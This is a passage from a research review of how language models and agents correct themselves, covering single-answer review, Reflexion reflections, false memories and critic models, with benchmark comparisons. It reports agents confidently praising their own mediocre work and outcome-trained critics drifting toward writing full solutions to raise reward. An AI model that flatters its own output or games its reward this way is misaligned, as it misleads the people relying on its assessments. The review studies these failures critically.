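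Kamoi and colleagues also separate three claims that papers tend to mix up. The first is that a method improves a model's answers through the model's own judgement, the second that it improves them with outside information, and the third that it gives better final answers than other methods. To test either of the first two, the starting point must be the best first answer the model could have given with the same resources. A method that searches the web only during the review doesn't meet this requirement, because the model could have searched before answering. A method that runs code during the review does, because there is little to run until the model has written some code. Testing the third claim requires a comparison with strong alternatives that use similar amounts of computation, such as majority voting, and many papers omit this comparison.

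By these standards, rerunning tests after every change is a well-supported way for an agent to correct itself, but rereading its own draft and deciding that the argument holds is not.

### The case for intrinsic self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that the damage Huang and colleagues measured came from the prompt and sampling settings. Huang's team instructed the models to "find problems", which implies that there are some. They also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with random sampling, so the verdict on the first answer was partly a matter of chance. Liu and colleagues instead used a neutral instruction, to verify whether the response gives the most appropriate answer, and set the sampling temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding.

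The wording did matter. With the "find problems" instruction, GPT-4's average over six datasets fell from 89.1% to 80.5%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fell from 73.8% to 62.1%. With the neutral instruction, the averages instead rose to 89.7% and 74.8%.

The neutral prompt's gains are small, though, at 0.6 to 1.1 points for the four main models. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, a difference of one question out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues report that the average gains are statistically significant but give no error bars, and they do not compare the loop, which uses three calls, with a vote over three answers. Temperature also can't explain all of the earlier losses, because Huang and colleagues had already set it to zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Of the other wordings they tried, the mildest lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by half a point, or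 one question in 200. Despite their contrasting titles, the two papers therefore both found that a neutral review barely changed the accuracy of the stronger models of that period.

When GPT-3.5 gave its first answer without explaining its reasoning, a review that made it reason before reaching a verdict raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. Asking for the reasoning from the start gave the same 75.92%. The small gain in this case may have come from the added reasoning rather than from any ability to detect errors.

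More recent models do gain a lot from self-correction on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models at temperature zero. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, in which the model must assign true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but can be checked just by going through the list. The other tasks shown here are BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

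| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5% | 2.1% | 34.6% → 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.75% | 13.25% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 4.0% | 2.9% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% |

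The changes are shares of all questions. On SAT, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Haiku could evidently tell its right SAT answers from its wrong ones, but on BBEH, corrections and new errors cancelled out. Within BBEH, review also tended to help more on puzzle types whose answers are easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although the verifiability ratings came from two language models.

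DeepSeek's score went up because it started with so few right answers. The model changed 63% of them to wrong ones and fixed only 17% of its wrong answers, so the gain probably doesn't reflect successful self-correction.

Stav and colleagues did not test majority voting, so it is unclear whether the extra calls would have helped more if used for voting. A model's own review works best on SAT, where external feedback is easy to get because a very short program can check a solution without error.

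### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This reasoning often contains corrections, such as "Wait, that's wrong".

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the model's own unfinished answer, and in the other it was in the user's message. The blind spot is the share of correction that disappears when the error is the model's own:

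blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 36.3% of cases when the error is its own and in 55.6% when the error is the user's, the blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct their own errors but mostly continued as if the errors were right.

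In reasoning models the blind spot was small or negative. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer on 91.6% of maths problems when the error was its own and on 88.9% when it was the user's. Models seem to have the ability to correct themselves before this training, since adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot of the ordinary models by 89.3%. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Typical reasoning examples contain dozens of words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example used to train ordinary chat models contains none.

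Experiments with planted errors overstate how much it matters in practice whether an error is presented as the model's own or the user's. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch.

Reasoning training does not always help, either. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model except DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy when researchers planted errors in its reasoning, including QwQ, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning did not teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct themselves in that language.

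These experiments measure correction while the model is still working on its answer. In tests by Stav and colleagues, a separate review afterwards raised the score of the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, by only about one point on the BBEH multiple-choice questions. They suggest that such a model may already have corrected what it can during its reasoning. Reinforcement learning appears to have moved self-correction into the first answer, which would leave less for a second pass to correct.

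### From single answers to agents

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to an agent's situation. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's recorded thoughts and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they added a copy of the wrong step as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the step.

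Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 53% of cases when the step appeared only in its own thoughts and in 93% when it also appeared as a user message. Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 87% with the memory entry. The effect was weaker in the two reasoning models. The rate for gpt-oss-20B was already 77%, and its changes were within the range of chance. Qwen3-30B improved clearly only with the memory entry.

An agent's harness could easily relabel the agent's claims in this way, but the experiment gives only modest reason to expect better work. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. The added copy also shows the model exactly which step to examine, and finding the error is usually the hard part. In a further test on one model, Chen and colleagues attributed part of the gain to setting the claim apart and the rest to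 the label. Each setting had only 30 problems, all single maths or logic questions rather than long runs. Relabelling also carries a risk. The models rarely adopted a wrong claim from an outside source by default, but one instruction to trust it removed that resistance.

When models try to correct single answers, they fail mainly because they cannot tell which answers are wrong. Real agent runs seem to have a different bottleneck, since in most of the research runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent had already found a severe flaw in its own work but did not fix it.

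A fluent diagnosis of a mistake is also weak evidence of good judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six recent models could recognise a teenager's writing, then told each model the correct answer and asked it to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. Each session was independent, so the study does not show whether the explanations would have helped on a later attempt.

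If the single-answer results carry over to agents, the equivalent of spoiling a right answer is abandoning a sound approach too early, which wastes hours of work. A harness that regularly tells an agent to find what is wrong with its approach would then be repeating the wording that led GPT-3.5 to give up correct answers, though none of these experiments tested that on an agent. Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can also run something and see what happens, though the agent that wrote the heating forecast did not.

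## Written reflections carried from one attempt to the next

A model reviewing a single answer usually cannot tell whether the answer is wrong. If a failed test or another signal from outside the model shows that an agent's attempt at a whole task failed, the model only has to work out why before the agent retries. Its written diagnosis is called a reflection, and the harness places it in the context of the next attempt.

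### The Reflexion algorithm

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built this into a loop:

1. The actor, an ordinary agent, attempts the task. Its context holds the task and any reflections from earlier attempts.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt, often with just a pass or a fail.
3. If the attempt failed, the reflection writer (another call to a language model) reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections. It writes a short diagnosis with advice for the next attempt.
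4. The harness adds this text to a memory buffer, which keeps only the last one to three reflections. It then resets the environment and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is in the buffer.

The evaluator varied by experiment. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, HotPotQA consists of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the other three tests consist of programming problems.

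| Test | What triggers a retry | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | A rule: the same action and response more than three times, or over 30 actions | About 22 points lower | 130 tasks solved |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions (GPT-4 with search) | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
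| MBPP, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| LeetCode Hard, 40 problems | Tests written by the model | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The HumanEval baseline is 80.1% in the paper's results table and 82% in its text, which may be why later papers quote different figures.

Every retry relied on a signal from outside the model, though some signals were better than others. On HotPotQA, the signal was the correct answer. Huang and colleagues showed that this can inflate a gain, but it cannot fully explain the gain here, because the agents without reflection also got to retry and never solved a question they had missed the first time.

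On the programming benchmarks, an interpreter determined whether each program passed, but the model chose the tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. These false passes probably explain why Reflexion lowered the MBPP score.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with one part removed at a time, on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with the full loop. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when its program was correct and kept editing it. With tests but no reflection, it stayed at 60%. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, but the drop to 52% matches what happens when models review single answers without feedback.

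Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the reflections weren't useful and the scores weren't rising. They concluded that the method cannot solve tasks that need a lot of exploration, which is a serious limitation for an agent that keeps refining one idea while better ones go untried. Reflexion also didn't help a weaker model, starchat-beta, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without reflection.

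### What a reflection adds to the error record

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It went to desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp, and picked up the mug. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and twice tried to use the lamp there. The environment returned "Nothing happens" each time, and the attempt failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. In the next attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

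The error record contained only "Nothing happens". In its reflection, the agent connected this failure to something it had seen many steps earlier. It also blamed itself for looking for the mug before the lamp, but this was wrong, since it took the mug first again and succeeded.

A success after a reflection doesn't prove that the reflection caused it. In a HotPotQA example, the agent had to find which actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was also in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*, and name his role. It looked up Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film's cast list, and answered wrongly. In the reflection printed with this example, the agent recommended searching for Gorden Kaye. On the next attempt, it instead looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the cast, and got the right answer.

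Controlled comparisons are better evidence. On HotPotQA questions with the supporting text supplied, agents given a reflection along with their last trajectory scored eight points higher than agents given only the trajectory. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared three kinds of memory for agents trained to improve over several attempts. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agents scored 34.8 with past trajectories, 56.4 with reflections and 55.9 with both. On MineSweeper they scored 69.5, 80.5 and 74.4, so adding trajectories to the reflections lowered the score. The paper attributes this to reflections alone being more focused. Gumaan's copying effect could also contribute, because a trajectory contains the text of the failed actions and a reflection usually doesn't.

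*AdaMEM* (2026) likewise found that giving an agent raw logs of past runs on ALFWorld was not enough unless a model first turned them into a strategy. Useful reflections also require more than a score. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), reflections based only on the reward lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

A reflection is much shorter than the trajectory it describes, and adds a judgement about which step caused the failure and a plan based on that judgement. It contains no new evidence, so anything in it that does not come from the trajectory, the score or the model's general knowledge is invented.

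### Memory confabulation

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, searched for invented diagnoses in public logs of Reflexion agents. They call it memory confabulation when an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it, even though the correct task appears at every environment reset.

The logs covered the 134 ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-3.5 and up to 15 attempts. In 50 tasks the agent needed at least one reflection. For each of these, Dixit and colleagues measured how many of the later reflections nearly copied an earlier one, and called the memory frozen if at least half did. The memory was frozen in 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent needed 7.6 attempts on average for these 16, compared with 1.5 for tasks whose reflections varied. This gap alone doesn't show that frozen memory caused the extra attempts, because harder tasks produce more failures and so more chances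 to repeat a reflection.

Dixit and colleagues looked for false reflections by checking whether each one named the object in the task, which they took from the task's filename. None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen tasks did. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The researchers report that the agent pursued this other task for 14 attempts.

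This check is crude, because a reflection can be useful without naming the object or wrong despite naming it. A result of exactly zero is also suspicious, because every reflection would seem to be about the wrong object if the numbering in the old logs did not match the task files. Dixit and colleagues do not report ruling this out. When they reran the tasks with GPT-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the agent still solved only two of the 16 tasks.

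They then tested whether the memory caused the failures by rerunning the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5 and wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the logs, and had not solved the other 14 after ten. Dixit and colleagues conclude that false memories caused the failures on those two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for the model.

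Neither conclusion is secure. An agent has no reflections to read on its first attempt, so if the two tasks were solved on the first try, the missing memory can't explain the success. The comparison is also between new runs and old logs, with no new run of GPT-3.5 using the standard memory. The paper's results table lists ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks as solved within ten attempts in the old logs, with the supposedly false memories in place, which contradicts the claim in the text that none were solved.

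There is clearer evidence that agents act on false memories. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" to doubling a number. On a maths problem with the answer 61, the agent recognised that 61 was correct but still gave 122. The researchers generated this case for illustration, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often.

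### Lessons shared between tasks

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended Reflexion so that lessons from one task could help with others. The agent first collects successful and failed runs on a set of training tasks. A model then compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task, or looks for patterns across several successes, and edits a list of general rules. Each new rule starts with a count of two. Edits and upvotes raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the harness deletes the rule when the count reaches zero. On a new task, the agent receives the full list and similar successful runs, and has one attempt.

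Unlike in Reflexion, the model can compare the failure with a successful run. However, a false rule now affects every task. A model votes on each rule after reading more runs, but nobody checks whether the agent does better without it.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared both methods against a baseline without reflection on five tests of tool use, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B throughout.

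| Method | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | BFCL V4 | ACEBench | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 40.2 |
| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 44.7 |
| ExpeL | 7.3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 63.0 | 37.9 |

Reflexion helped on four of the five tests. Both methods scored below the plain model on VitaBench, which covers deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings. Dong and colleagues describe it as the test with the longest tasks. Most of Reflexion's loss came from the in-store tasks, where the score fell from 24.8 to 11.0.

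Dong and colleagues' explanation is that the model that failed also writes the critique. If a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, nothing in the context contradicts the failed plan, so the critique tends to repeat it. This fits poorly with another of their results. When they deliberately corrupted the tools' replies on VitaBench, Reflexion scored 7.8 and the plain model 3.3. When the simulated user was confusing, Reflexion scored 0.2 and the plain model 5.5.

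These numbers warrant some caution because Dong and colleagues were comparing Reflexion and ExpeL with their own method, and they took most of the baseline scores from other papers. They also do not describe what signal triggered the Reflexion agent's retries. The original method depends on that signal, so a poor one could account for much of the loss.

### Making reflections more reliable

A false reflection can prevent an agent from discovering its mistake. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always fails with a certain setting. The agent never uses that setting again, so it never sees the setting work.

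One proposed fix is to require each reflection to cite evidence from the run. Dixit and colleagues tested this by making the model quote the failed step and the environment's response before giving a cause and a plan. The agent solved two of the 16 frozen tasks, the same number as with no memory. In a stricter version, a program extracted the failed and repeated actions from the log and put them in the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, and near-copies fell from 64% to 10%, but the agent solved only three tasks. The prompt also restated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so the 86% is partly due to that instruction.

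The programmatic version did no better on four HumanEval problems with frozen memories. The agent solved two of them before the change and two after it, failing one it had previously solved and solving one it had previously failed. It solved the new one on its first attempt, before it had written any reflection. On the two problems where it still wrote reflections, they became more repetitive. Du also points out that the cited evidence may be real but unrepresentative. For example, three failures could all have happened during the same server outage.

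Another fix is to let memories expire, so that the agent eventually retries the rejected option. Du calls such measures necessary but underdeveloped, and notes that benchmarks rarely test forgetting. Reflexion's short buffer is a simple form of expiry, but it doesn't help if the agent writes the same false diagnosis after every failure.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that removing false beliefs from an agent's notes helps. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 explored a simulated island for 30 hours, keeping notes that survived when the harness cleared their context every hour. They rarely deleted anything from their notes. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones on later building and climbing tasks, and deleting a false belief improved performance further. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a rock,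 then tried again from a greater height and succeeded. The new attempt corrected the note, which further reflection on the old attempt might not have done.

A stricter fix is to store only what the environment has confirmed. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) divides an agent's memory into accepted, pending and rejected entries. The variant that was not trained to judge how reliable its evidence was accepted more false entries than any other variant tested. This result concerns the contents of the memory, and cleaner contents did not lead to many more solved tasks in Dixit and colleagues' experiments.

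Facts are also easier to confirm than explanations. In the garden example, the validation score confirms that a pretrained network reached 76% after ten minutes of training, but not that pretrained networks are unsuitable for leaves. If the memory kept the score and marked the explanation as untested, the agent could still try training the network for longer. A reflection that presents both as lessons could make it abandon the approach for good.

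## Critic models that comment during the run

Unlike a reflection, a critic's comment reaches the agent during the attempt. The critic can be a separate model or a separate call to the agent's own model. In the garden example, a critic might read the log after the tenth change to the learning rate and tell the agent that the score has barely moved and that it has never tried a pretrained network. If the agent acts on this, it can recover without a second attempt. But the critic has to judge unfinished work, in which a mistake and a reasonable intermediate step can look alike. A wrong comment may derail an agent that was about to succeed.

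### Choices in designing a critic

Four systems from 2026 show the range of designs. *Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026) presents a critic for coding agents that follows up on each correction until the agent has fixed the problem. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie et al., 2026) describes small models trained to advise larger coding agents. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) presents Caddie, a small critic trained on whether the agents it advised succeeded. Anthropic built an evaluator agent into its harness for long coding tasks.

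| System | What the critic sees | When it speaks | What it writes | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | The task, the 30 newest messages, a shortened history, its own earlier notes | At signs of trouble, when the agent tries to finish, and every 5 or 10 turns | One specific correction and a way to check it | GPT-5.6 Sol by default |
| *Steer, Don't Solve* | The start of the run, the latest steps, its own earlier feedback | Every 5 or 10 steps | A sentence or two of strategy, no code | Trained model of 4 or 8 billion parameters |
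| Caddie | The same history as the agent | When the agent asks, at most three times | A diagnosis and advice | Trained model of 4 billion parameters |
| Anthropic's evaluator | The running application and agreed criteria | After each stage, or once at the end | Grades and a list of bugs | Claude |

If a critic reviews the run at fixed intervals, the agent may repeat a failing command several times before the next review. Reviews triggered by errors can avoid this delay but miss silent failures, such as edits to the wrong file.

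The strictest option is to judge every action before it runs, which suits tasks with irreversible mistakes, such as refunding the wrong purchase. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to do this for customer-service agents. Adding it to their trained 8-billion-parameter agent raised success on telecom tasks from 30.6% to 38.9%, left success on retail tasks almost unchanged, and lowered success on telehealth tasks from 37.5% to 32.5%. The telecom set has only 18 tasks and the telehealth set only 20.

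### How Opera handles a correction

Opera sits between the harness and the model, and reads each request that the harness sends. Its critic cannot run commands or open files. A correction goes through these steps:

1. Review: a program calls the critic when the agent tries to finish, repeats a command three times, has three failures in a row, or takes six actions without a successful edit. Otherwise the critic reviews the run every 5 turns, or every 10 on the longest tasks.
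2. Candidate note: the critic either lets the agent continue or writes a note about one problem. The note must cite evidence, state the required change, and set a criterion for when the problem counts as resolved. It must also use one of nine problem types, such as a violated requirement or a misread error.
3. Filters: simple rules discard notes that mention hidden tests or repeat a suggestion within six turns. While one note is open, the critic may update it but not open another.
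4. Audit: a separate call to the critic model checks that the evidence supports the diagnosis and that the correction is necessary. It can accept or reject the note but not rewrite it.
5. Delivery: Opera inserts the note into the context as a single message. If the agent was trying to finish, the note replaces that attempt.

In Opera, later reviews can improve a note's advice, but the criterion for closing the note stays fixed. Opera distinguishes whether the agent followed the advice from whether the problem went away. It closes the note only when a second audit finds that the criterion is met, and then removes the message from the context.

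In one run, an agent looking for a piece of networking code searched eight times with an option its search tool did not support. It had also suppressed error messages, so each search returned nothing. The critic pointed out that the empty results came from the suppressed error and supplied a search command that would work. The agent ran that command word for word, found the right file, and produced a final patch that passed the hidden tests. Without the critic, the agent had failed this task in all three runs.

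This is a clear fix for a repeated failing action. Opera is a weaker test of whether a critic can make an agent drop a whole approach, because Opera prompts the agent to fit the correction into its current plan, and about 80% of the notes that one agent received concerned errors in code edits.

### Opera's results

Mei and colleagues tested Opera on 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), 100 repository tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 113 long engineering tasks (DeepSWE). The table shows the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. The critic was GPT-5.6 Sol, except in the first row.

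| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Best of four rival critics | 71.9% | 78.7% | 39.5% |
| Opera without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

Opera scored at most 1.9 points higher than the best rival critic, which is within the variation between runs. The rival critics also helped, so the evidence that a capable critic improves this agent is stronger than the evidence for Opera's particular design. The audits are the best-supported part of that design. Without them, Opera lost about two thirds of its gain on Terminal-Bench and half of its gain on DeepSWE, which suggests that many of the critic's unfiltered notes were harmful.

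With a critic, the weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. It solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without one. Muse Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, nearly tripled its DeepSWE score, but from a low base. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained little on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, where it was already strong, but improved substantially on DeepSWE.

Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE when they served as their own critics, at least as much as with Claude as critic. For Qwen3.5-9B, self-critique added at most 2.7 points on any benchmark. A weak model probably misses the same errors when it reviews as when it acts.

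With comments from a critic, stronger agents more often solved tasks they had never solved alone, but they also more often failed tasks they had always solved. They tended to act on comments sooner, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad ones. Comments that identified a faulty code change were associated with gains for every agent, while those that only corrected an agent's reading of an error were associated with slight losses for three of the four. Opera did not assign the types of comment at random, so this is only an association, but it fits the pattern in Fei and colleagues' research runs, where agents diagnosed a flaw and left it in place.

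### Small critics trained to give strategy

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a small critic could work if it left the coding to the agent. They had Claude Opus 4.6 comment on the runs of weaker agents, and trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the comments. They then sampled ten comments at a time from the smaller critic, had Opus pick the best and worst for correctness and clarity, and trained the critic to prefer the best over the worst.

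The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that each agent solved.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Opus 4.6 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | not run |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | not run |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | not run |
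| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | not run |

The trained critic helped every agent. The scores are slightly inflated because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of two review intervals for each entry. These agents are also far weaker than the leading agents of 2026, which have less room to improve on this benchmark.

GPT-OSS-20B solved almost five times as many problems with the trained critic as without one, but not mainly because it broke out of loops. It ran the same command three times in a row in 94.4% of its runs with the critic, compared with 98.6% without. Part of the improvement came from submitting work more often, in 99.6% of runs with the critic and 58.4% without. After step 100 of 150, the critic's instructions included a reminder to recommend submission. With an untrained critic, the agent submitted almost as often but solved fewer than half as many problems as with the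 trained one, so the advice itself also mattered. On one Django problem, the trained critic commented 13 times, repeating much the same advice, and the agent stopped acting on it.

Agents solved more problems when the critic could write code. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus give commands and code instead of only strategy, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of problems, up from 26.8%, and Qwen3-Next-80B solved 48.0%, up from 38.2%. Much of the extra gain came from copying. In a sample of 50 problems, the agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from Opus on 23, compared with one when Opus gave only strategy. Some of that code may have been memorized, since OpenAI's audit found that leading models had trained on some of these problems. Copying also failed when the critic hedged. In one case Opus offered two possible fixes, and the agent chose the wrong one and wrote 46 lines around it.

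Training the small critics only on strategy comments did not clearly help. They beat critics trained on detailed comments by six problems out of 500 with one agent and by three with the other. Training also did not fully enforce the rule against specifics. In one printed example, the trained critic named the exact file and line to examine.

### Caddie and training on outcomes

Imitating a stronger model's comments limits the critic to what that model would say. Polezhaev and colleagues instead rewarded their critic for results. During training, they paused the agent at a random step and had the critic write 16 different comments. The agent then continued the task once from each comment, and each comment received a reward of 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The training signal for comment i compares its reward Rᵢ with the other 15:

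signal = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 continuations succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. After normalization, the four successful comments get a reward of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Reinforcement learning then updates only the critic's weights, making comments like the successful ones more likely.

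The main test was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from two to four passages. The agent searched 20 supplied passages and could ask for advice up to three times. The table shows the share of 200 questions answered correctly, averaged over eight runs. "Prompted" critics had instructions but no special training.

| Agent | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
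| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |

Caddie's main result is a gain of 25.31 points with Qwen3-4B. It trained only with that agent, but it also improved much larger models. The prompted Kimi K3 critic helped the two agents that scored below Kimi K3 on this test and hurt the other two, including Kimi K3 itself. Caddie started as Qwen3-4B, the weakest agent in the table, yet it helped stronger agents, so a critic can give good advice without being good at the task itself.

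The gains were smaller when the agents had to search Wikipedia, where a separately trained critic added 10.75 points for Qwen3-4B but only 0.8 for Qwen3.8-27B. All the MuSiQue runs also had a context of only 8,192 tokens, far less than a coding agent has. A badly timed comment could lower accuracy. When Polezhaev and colleagues forced a comment at step 3, Qwen3-4B answered 17.8% of questions correctly, fewer than in the main experiment with no critic. When the comment came at step 4, it answered 30.9% correctly.

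Training on outcomes can teach a critic to solve the task itself instead of advising the agent. In separate experiments on maths problems, the critic increasingly wrote complete solutions after a few hundred training steps, and the agent could follow them. The reward favours this because a correct solution that the agent always copies gets 1, whereas general advice that leads to success in 60% of continuations gets 0.6 on average. This was harder on MuSiQue, where the agent still had to search for evidence that the critic had not seen. In some web-search and customer-service examples, however, Caddie gave the exact answer or the exact function to call. A critic that solves the task may raise the score, but it has not learned advice that other agents can use on other tasks.

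### Anthropic's evaluator agent

A critic that only reads a transcript is limited in what it can find. The evaluator in Anthropic's 2026 harness tests the product instead. One agent plans an application, a generator writes it, and the evaluator operates the finished program through a web browser as a user would. It tests the interface, the server functions behind it and the database, then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the generator must fix the problems. Before each stage of work, the generator and evaluator agree on what "done" will mean. For one stage of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

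Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents confidently praised their own work even when it was clearly mediocre, especially on matters of taste such as design. Separation alone did not fix this, as early evaluators found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer read the logs and rewrote the evaluator's instructions over several rounds, and found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

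In a related experiment on web design, the engineer also told the generator to decide after each evaluation whether to refine its current direction or switch to an entirely different one. When designing a site for a Dutch art museum, the generator refined a conventional dark page for nine rounds, then replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through. This is one of the few reports of a critic loop leading an agent to abandon a workable approach, although the instruction to consider switching may have contributed as much as the critic. The engineer also regularly preferred a middle version to the final one, so continued criticism did not always improve the work.

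The evidence is Anthropic's own account of a few runs. The full harness built a playable game where a single agent produced a broken one, but it cost more than 20 times as much. It also added the planner and the staged agreements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. When Anthropic moved to Opus 4.6, it limited the evaluator to checks at the end of the build and found it an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already handle. On a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still caught missing features, such as a record button that captured no sound.

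### New information, a different context or more compute

Small critics helped mainly because of what they had learned in training, and the extra model calls achieved little. If the calls alone explained the gain, a developer could spend the same money on a longer run or a second attempt. On MuSiQue, an untrained Qwen3-4B critic that was the same size as Caddie and could comment as often added only 1.7 points for the Qwen3-4B agent. On SWE-bench Verified, an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic made GPT-OSS-120B worse. In one case, a trained critic also reduced the total cost, because the agent needed fewer steps. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 25.2% of problems at $0.03 each with a trained 8-billion-parameter critic, against 20.0% at $0.08 each alone.

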